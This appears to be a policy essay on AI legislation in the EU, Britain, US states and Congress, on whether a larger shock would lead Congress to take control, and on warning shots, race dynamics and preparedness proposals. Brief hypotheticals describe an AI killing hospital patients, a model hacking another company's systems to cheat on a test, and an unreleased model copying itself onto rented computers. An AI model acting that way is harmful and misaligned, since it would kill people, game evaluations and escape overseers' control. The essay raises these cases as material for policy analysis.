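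There is a reasonable case for putting international agreement first. The leading developers are mostly American and Chinese, and a company could withhold a model from Britain more easily than from the whole European Union. But the G20 summit, whose members include the United States and China, is not until November 2027, nearly five years after ChatGPT's release. In September Burnham proposed a single set of global standards at the United Nations, a few hours after President Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in AI (Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). As of that month, Britain had also not signed a declaration led by Finland that called for human control of AI (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*). Given its preference for international agreement, Britain could at least have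 explained why this agreement was the wrong one.

Burnham accepted that governments might have to start working on safeguards before the summit. For now he is relying partly on a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. He acknowledged that the bill doesn't fully deal with AI.

### Four explanations compared

| Legislature | Who has to agree | One party in control? | Earlier bill to build on? | Main developers nearby | Frontier AI law |
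|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Parliament and Council | No | Yes, from 2021 | Mistral, Aleph Alpha | 2024 |
| California | Two chambers and the governor | Yes | SB 1047, for the second attempt | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | 2025 |
| New York | Two chambers and the governor | Yes | Partly, SB 1047 | Few | 2025 |
| Illinois | Two chambers and the governor | Yes | Yes, two other states' laws | Few | 2026 |
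| Britain | In practice, the government | Yes | No published government bill | Google DeepMind | None |
| US Congress, 2025–26 | Two chambers, usually 60 senators, and the president | Yes | Many | The same as California | None |

The European Union acted before Britain even though it has more veto points, the places where someone can stop a bill. Britain's few veto points let its government do what it wants, and it has chosen to wait. Veto points do seem to help explain the difference between Congress and the states, but the filibuster is probably not the main reason. Each state bill in the earlier table won votes from more than 70% of the state's senators, so a 60% rule would not have stopped any of them. A governor vetoed the one bill that failed.

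One-party control doesn't explain the difference either. Labour had it in Britain and Republicans had it in Washington, and neither passed a law, while the European Parliament has no majority party. Democrats controlled all three states, but they didn't pass every law alone. They held only 78 of the 118 seats in the Illinois House, so at least 32 Republicans must have voted for SB 315.

The best explanation for why some legislatures responded quickly is that they already had a bill in progress. The European Parliament could respond to ChatGPT by amending the Commission's proposed AI law, and Illinois could use a text that two other states had already negotiated with the industry. However, Congress had many AI bills in 2026 and passed none of them. Unlike Congress, the Parliament and the member governments had already committed to finishing an AI law, and they wanted to do so before the European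 elections of June 2024.

Closeness to the industry seems to affect what a law requires more than whether it passes. France and Germany wanted weaker rules when they had companies to protect, and California's governor rejected the strict bill, while Illinois, far from the industry, added audits. Yet California was also the first state to pass a frontier AI law. New York is an exception to the pattern, because Hochul weakened its bill although few of the main developers are based there. Companies can also favour a law. Executives from Meta and Microsoft told British legislators in February 2026 that they would welcome more consistent global standards, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. Burnham's preference for international principles suits these companies, though that doesn't show they caused it.

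These cases aren't enough to determine how much each explanation contributes. The three state laws are close to a single case, because they share a core text and Democrats held both chambers and the governorship in all three states. Britain differs from the European Union in several ways at once: it had no bill under way, its market is smaller, and it depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models. A frontier AI law in a state under Republican control would help separate the effect of party from the other explanations, especially if its legislators wrote their own text.

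## Would a larger shock lead Congress to take control?

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI despite a year of alarming news about it, and many people worried about AI expect Congress to take control only after something worse happens. Taking control could mean anything from a reporting rule to a national AI project, and a shock could easily lead to one without the other.

### Four degrees of control

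Congress can't run an AI company or inspect one every day, so in practice it would take control by passing a law that lets the government do one or more of the following.

| Degree | What the government could do | Nearest federal measure so far |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Learn about tests and accidents | Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked in January 2025 |
| Power to halt | Suspend an existing model | The Commerce Department's 18-day restrictions on two Anthropic models |
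| Licensing | Forbid the release or training of a model without permission | Bills only |
| Public ownership | Own a developer or direct its work | None |

A government doesn't have to go through these steps in order. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two models even though no federal law required developers to report on them.

Some proposals stop short of government control. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, suggests registers of frontier models and autonomous agents, which would at least let the government know what exists. Hadfield thinks people argue too much about what the rules for AI should be and neglect the institutions that would write and apply them. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a draft that Senate negotiators were considering in September. It would have given AI companies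 a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable precautions, and let the government block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws.

Public ownership would give the government the most power, but it might speed AI up, so it may not suit people who want Congress to take control for the sake of safety. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that putting the country's computing resources under one organisation would by itself bring larger models forward by about a year. A full national project could train a model with 3 × 10²⁹ operations, 3,000 times the threshold in the state laws, by the end of 2027 instead of the end of the decade. The yearly cost would be a smaller share of the economy than NASA's budget was during the Apollo programme.

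### Could Congress act without a disaster?

Optimists argue that Congress could take control before anything terrible happens, because AI endangers lawmakers themselves. Politicians can survive an oil spill or a bank failure and then respond to it, but a single AI disaster could kill everyone, and there may be no smaller one first.

The anthrax letters of 2001 give this premise some support. That October, someone mailed anthrax spores to two senators. President Bush signed a bioterrorism law 240 days after an aide opened the first of those letters, and the law required laboratories that held dangerous pathogens to register with the government. However, the letters also killed five people and came just after the September attacks, so members had other reasons to act. One member's vote is also very unlikely to determine whether humanity survives but may well anger a donor, so even a lawmaker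 in danger can prefer to let someone else take the political risk.

The next premise is that lawmakers can understand the danger without seeing it happen. Concern spread in 2026 without any known deaths, and more House Democrats signed the September request for votes than the August letters, though the election was closer by then. According to Newsweek, Sen. Bernie Sanders said after the midterms that people in the Senate were "beginning to wake up", but wondered whether it was happening fast enough. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that consensus was hard to reach and that Trump still opposed regulation. The premise is probably true of many members, but a president who disagrees can veto their bills.

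Optimists also argue that nuclear weapons are the right comparison, because governments took them seriously before anyone had seen one explode. The US government did, but slowly. *IV. The Project*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, recounts that after Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research funding, and the full effort began only in December 1941. Roosevelt also secretly decided to build the bomb. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to eliminate atomic weapons but couldn't agree on how. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a government will take over a powerful technology, but weak evidence that it will hold one back or that Congress will be in charge.

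The response to ozone depletion is a better precedent for restraint. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals responsible. The US Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0, before the damage had hurt many people. But chemical companies could switch to substitutes at a modest cost, while an AI company has no obvious substitute for a more capable model.

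### Who recognises a warning shot?

A warning shot does limited damage by definition, which makes it easy to dismiss. One person may conclude from it that the danger is real and another that the company has fixed the bug. Sceptics say that calling an event a "warning shot" is therefore a judgement rather than an observation, and that most people who make it were already worried.

Repeated incidents may even reassure people. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after NASA had come to see damaged seals as normal because earlier flights had survived them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the disaster, called this the "normalisation of deviance".

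Even a disaster caused by AI might be hard to recognise as one. Imagine that an AI system controls intensive-care equipment in many hospitals, decides that its patients would suffer less if they were dead, and kills several thousand of them. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a faulty update, while their lawyers look for explanations that protect the hospitals. By the time investigators find the common cause, much of the public may already believe a different explanation.

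The response to the July incidents fits the sceptics' view fairly well. The first members to introduce bills or write to OpenAI, such as Ted Lieu and Andy Ogles, were already worried about AI. But people who follow a subject will always respond first, whether or not an event also persuades others. A fair test would be to ask previously uninterested members the same questions before and after an incident.

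If recognition depends on what people already believe, advocates should explain the risks before an incident happens. A senator who has heard a specific prediction, such as that a model might break into another company's systems to cheat on a test, will find it harder to call it a fluke when it happens. Even incidents that persuade nobody can help prevent later ones. Investigators study aircraft accidents in detail for this reason, and investigators could do the same for AI incidents if they had the records.

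### Can a shock speed up a race?

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a warning shot could fail even if everyone recognised it. Tan models two rivals, such as the United States and China, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the mental work people can. In the simplest version, the winner takes the whole prize, but a disaster hurts both sides equally.

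Let *V* be the value of the prize, π the chance that deployment goes safely, *D* the cost of a disaster to each side, and *I* the cost of deploying. The payoffs are:

- for the side that deploys first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- for the other side: −(1 − π)*D*.

Going first is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*. The disaster term is the same for both sides and cancels out, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect who wants to go first. The table gives an example where π is 0.8 and *I* is 10.

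| How valuable the prize must be | If a disaster costs each side 100 | If it costs each side 200 |
|---|---|---|
| For a side to want to deploy first | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| For that side to expect a gain overall | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| For both sides together to expect a gain | 62.5 | 112.5 |

Suppose a warning shot convinces both sides that a disaster would mean a loss of 200 instead of 100. They still deploy once the prize is worth 12.5. But what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of prize values where they deploy even though they expect to end up worse off, now extends up to 62.5 instead of 37.5.

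The shock speeds up the race if each side thinks it is the safer one. Suppose each side thinks it has a 0.8 chance of deploying safely and its rival has a 0.75 chance. Each then sees letting its rival go first as more dangerous than going first itself. The value needed for deployment falls to 6.25 if the loss from a disaster is 100, and to zero if the loss is 200.

These results assume that if one side holds back, its rival will deploy. If both sides would wait, neither suffers the disaster, so its size again affects their decisions. In a 2025 RAND study, Abraham, Kavner and Moon model the decision before a race begins and find that both sides can stably hold back if the harm from losing control of AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the race has already begun, but the two countries could still change course if each could check that the other had too.

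Tan also treats a warning shot as information about how bad a disaster would be. The July incidents mostly showed how well companies control their models, which is closer to π. If both sides lowered π from 0.8 to 0.5, they would wait until the prize was worth 20 instead of 12.5, so a shock of that kind slows the race even in Tan's model.

Tan accepts that a warning shot could work if it led governments to change the payoffs, as a legislature can. Suppose a law made whoever deploys first liable for an extra 50 if disaster follows. In the example, the value needed for deployment would rise from 12.5 to 25. Raising it to 62.5, the level at which both sides together expect a gain, would require an extra liability of 200, twice each side's loss from the disaster. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post collateral worth twice the losses from global ruin, but argues that a smaller amount would still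 help. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would also raise the value needed for deployment for American developers, but Congress can't impose it on Chinese developers unless they do business in the United States.

### How the forecasts have done

Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the US government would end up in charge of developing superintelligence, because it would not leave something so important for national security to a start-up. He expected frightening demonstrations of AI, then a "somber" mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027, and a government project under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He doubted that the government would literally nationalise the companies, and thought they might work with the Pentagon much as Boeing does. He thought Congress would have to take part, because the project would be expensive and would need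 checks and balances.

Another common prediction was that the executive branch would take control first and Congress would ratify it later. Officials would first monitor the companies informally, then use existing laws such as export controls if they became worried, and get new laws once the crisis was obvious.

| Prediction | Position in early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening demonstrations, such as autonomous hacking | Claude Mythos Preview, then the attack on Hugging Face | Right |
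| A sombre mood in Washington around 2026–27 | Alarm in both parties, but Trump called the danger a hoax in September | Partly right |
| The leading companies merge more or less voluntarily | They still compete, and have made voluntary safety pledges | Wrong so far |
| Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power | It has not | Wrong so far |
| A government AGI project by late 2026, 2027 or 2028 | None | Still open |
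| The executive acts first, under existing laws | Export restrictions in June, lifted after 18 days | Mostly right |
| Congress ratifies this later | No law, and several bills that would also limit the executive | Wrong so far |

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) assessed Aschenbrenner's predictions against events up to 21 May 2026. It found that most of his predictions about technology and energy had come true or were on track, but that most of his political predictions had failed or the opposite had happened. He expected the government to tighten export controls, but it loosened them. In November 2025 Trump announced the Genesis Mission in language that recalled the Manhattan Project, but it directed national laboratories to use AI for science and left the AI companies alone. The June restrictions on Anthropic, which came after this assessment, moved policy slightly toward what Aschenbrenner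 had predicted. He seems to have been right that officials would come to see frontier AI as a security matter, but wrong to assume that they would therefore want to run it.

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Will There Be Major AI Legislation Before 2025?* (2023), Samuel Hammond wrote that the chance of Congress passing a major AI law within 12 to 18 months might not be high, but was higher than most people thought. He also bet $800 against another person's $400 that the president would sign one by 10 January 2025. As a pure gamble, that bet makes sense only if the chance is above two-thirds, so it implied much more confidence than he expressed in the article.

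Congress had not passed a major law on frontier AI by that date, and still hasn't. The TAKE IT DOWN Act came four months after the deadline and deals with a much narrower problem. This outcome is strong evidence against the odds Hammond accepted, but it doesn't refute the cautious version of the forecast, since an event with a 30% chance usually doesn't happen.

Hammond's main precedent was Covid-19. In March 2020, Congress passed a $2.2 trillion relief act about two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, which almost nobody would have predicted that January. Hammond was right that we can infer little from a quiet decade about what Congress will do in a crisis. But the virus was killing Americans, the relief act mostly gave money away, and the president wanted it. None of this has been true of a bill to restrain AI. A larger shock could kill Americans, and it might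 also lead the president to support such a bill.

### Preparing before the next shock

Several proposals would have Congress act before it knows what the next shock will be. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) assume that AI might transform society within ten years, that nobody knows how, that governments will have to oversee it to some degree, and that they need years to learn how. Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while spending almost without limit on their ability to regulate later.

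They ask Congress to do several things soon:

- make developers report to a federal agency on their models, with outside audits to follow
- protect employees who report serious dangers, even if nobody has broken a law
- give the federal testing centre, CAISI, a permanent legal basis and more money (its British counterpart has roughly ten times as much)
- let an agency define which models the rules cover, and update the definition.

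California's vetoed SB 1047, which set a fixed training-cost threshold of $100 million, illustrates the last point. A few months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

Winter and Bullock anticipate the objection that a government will find excuses to use new tools. They reply that most of these measures only gather information. They left out wider emergency powers because they thought the government was already abusing such powers in its dispute with Anthropic over military contracts. The June restrictions made that caution look sensible.

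A harder objection is that it's unclear whether Congress or an agency would hold the option to regulate. If the government needs a second law before it can regulate, that law will have to get past the same congressional leaders, filibuster and veto as the first. Winter and Bullock themselves point out that only 27 bills became law in 2023. If the government doesn't need a second law, Congress has handed the decision to an agency that answers to the president.

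LawAI, the institute where both of them work, describes a partial solution (LawAI 2026). Congress could pass detailed rules now that take effect only when a stated condition is met. In LawAI's example, the rules would take effect once an automated system can identify which models the law covers, with error rates of at most 1% and a price of at most $10,000 per model. But the commerce secretary would decide whether the condition had been met, and LawAI concedes that an administration opposed to regulation could delay that decision. After the summer's incidents, LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold went further than the April essay and called for mandatory incident reports, the ability to investigate serious incidents, and clearly defined powers to respond, all before the next major incident.

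*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) recommends planning around what a government needs to be able to do, because nobody can predict which crisis will come. Britain's official list of risks put pandemic flu at the top from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a virus that people spread without symptoms. The paper recommends working through many different scenarios instead. For example, planners could consider who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, which agency would be in charge, and what legal power that agency would need to shut the computers down.

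A pilot exercise rated 13 of 65 possible government capabilities. Coordinating institutions and acting jointly with other countries helped in the most scenarios. Containing models already in use ranked first when the count included only measures that would stop a crisis outright. Each result rests on at most two ratings, so the order could easily change. The paper addresses governments in general, but Congress could require and fund such an exercise, then pass laws to create any legal powers found to be missing. Passing those laws is the main difficulty, because the exercise would only identify which ones are needed.

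Barnett (2026) worries in *The Closing Window* that governments will decide to restrain AI only when they no longer can. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are fairly easy to detect, but a finished model can run on a few. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy of a model has been deleted. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has also been falling by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, depending on the estimate. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years at the slow rate and about 3 × 10²² at the fast one. Either figure would fall below the threshold in the July FRONTIER Act, which officials could not lower.

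Barnett wants new chips to verify their location and governments to fund research on monitoring how people use the chips. Developers would have to report their models' abilities, any incidents and their stocks of chips. Congress could legislate for all of this, while talks with China would fall mainly to the president. Barnett works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, and describes the present costs as relatively small. That's plausible for reporting but less obvious for a chip that stops working if it can't verify its location, since foreign customers might prefer a Chinese one.

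Barnett argues that governments should act early because nobody will see the point of no return coming. But that would be equally true in any year, so Congress can't use it to decide how much to spend or restrict now.

### Signs of control and signs of deference

If a larger shock does lead to a law, the size of the vote won't indicate whether Congress or the executive is in control. The Senate passed the PATRIOT Act almost unanimously, and the act gave the executive most of what it wanted. A power to halt AI models could leave either branch in control, depending on what an official has to prove before using it and whether it expires unless Congress renews it.

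The clearest sign that Congress had taken control would be a law that the president had opposed. For example, Congress could put government testers inside the companies over Trump's objections, either by overriding a veto or by attaching the measure to a bill he needed. If it instead copied the voluntary White House accord into law in 2027 and left enforcement to the commerce secretary, the promises would become binding, but Congress would still mostly be deferring to the president.

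Another sign of congressional control is who receives incident reports. If they go only to an agency that chooses what to pass on, Congress depends on the executive. Congress would be more independent if its committees received the reports at the same time as the agency, could demand the original logs, and employed people who could understand them.

If the administration did not answer a request like the five senators' August letter, a Congress in control would issue a subpoena, cut funding or block a nominee.

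When Congress and the president want the same thing, as they might in the first weeks after a disaster, observers can't tell whether Congress is taking control or deferring to the president. The first disagreement between the two branches would show which it was doing, for example if the president asked to renew an emergency power and Congress had to decide whether to let it lapse.
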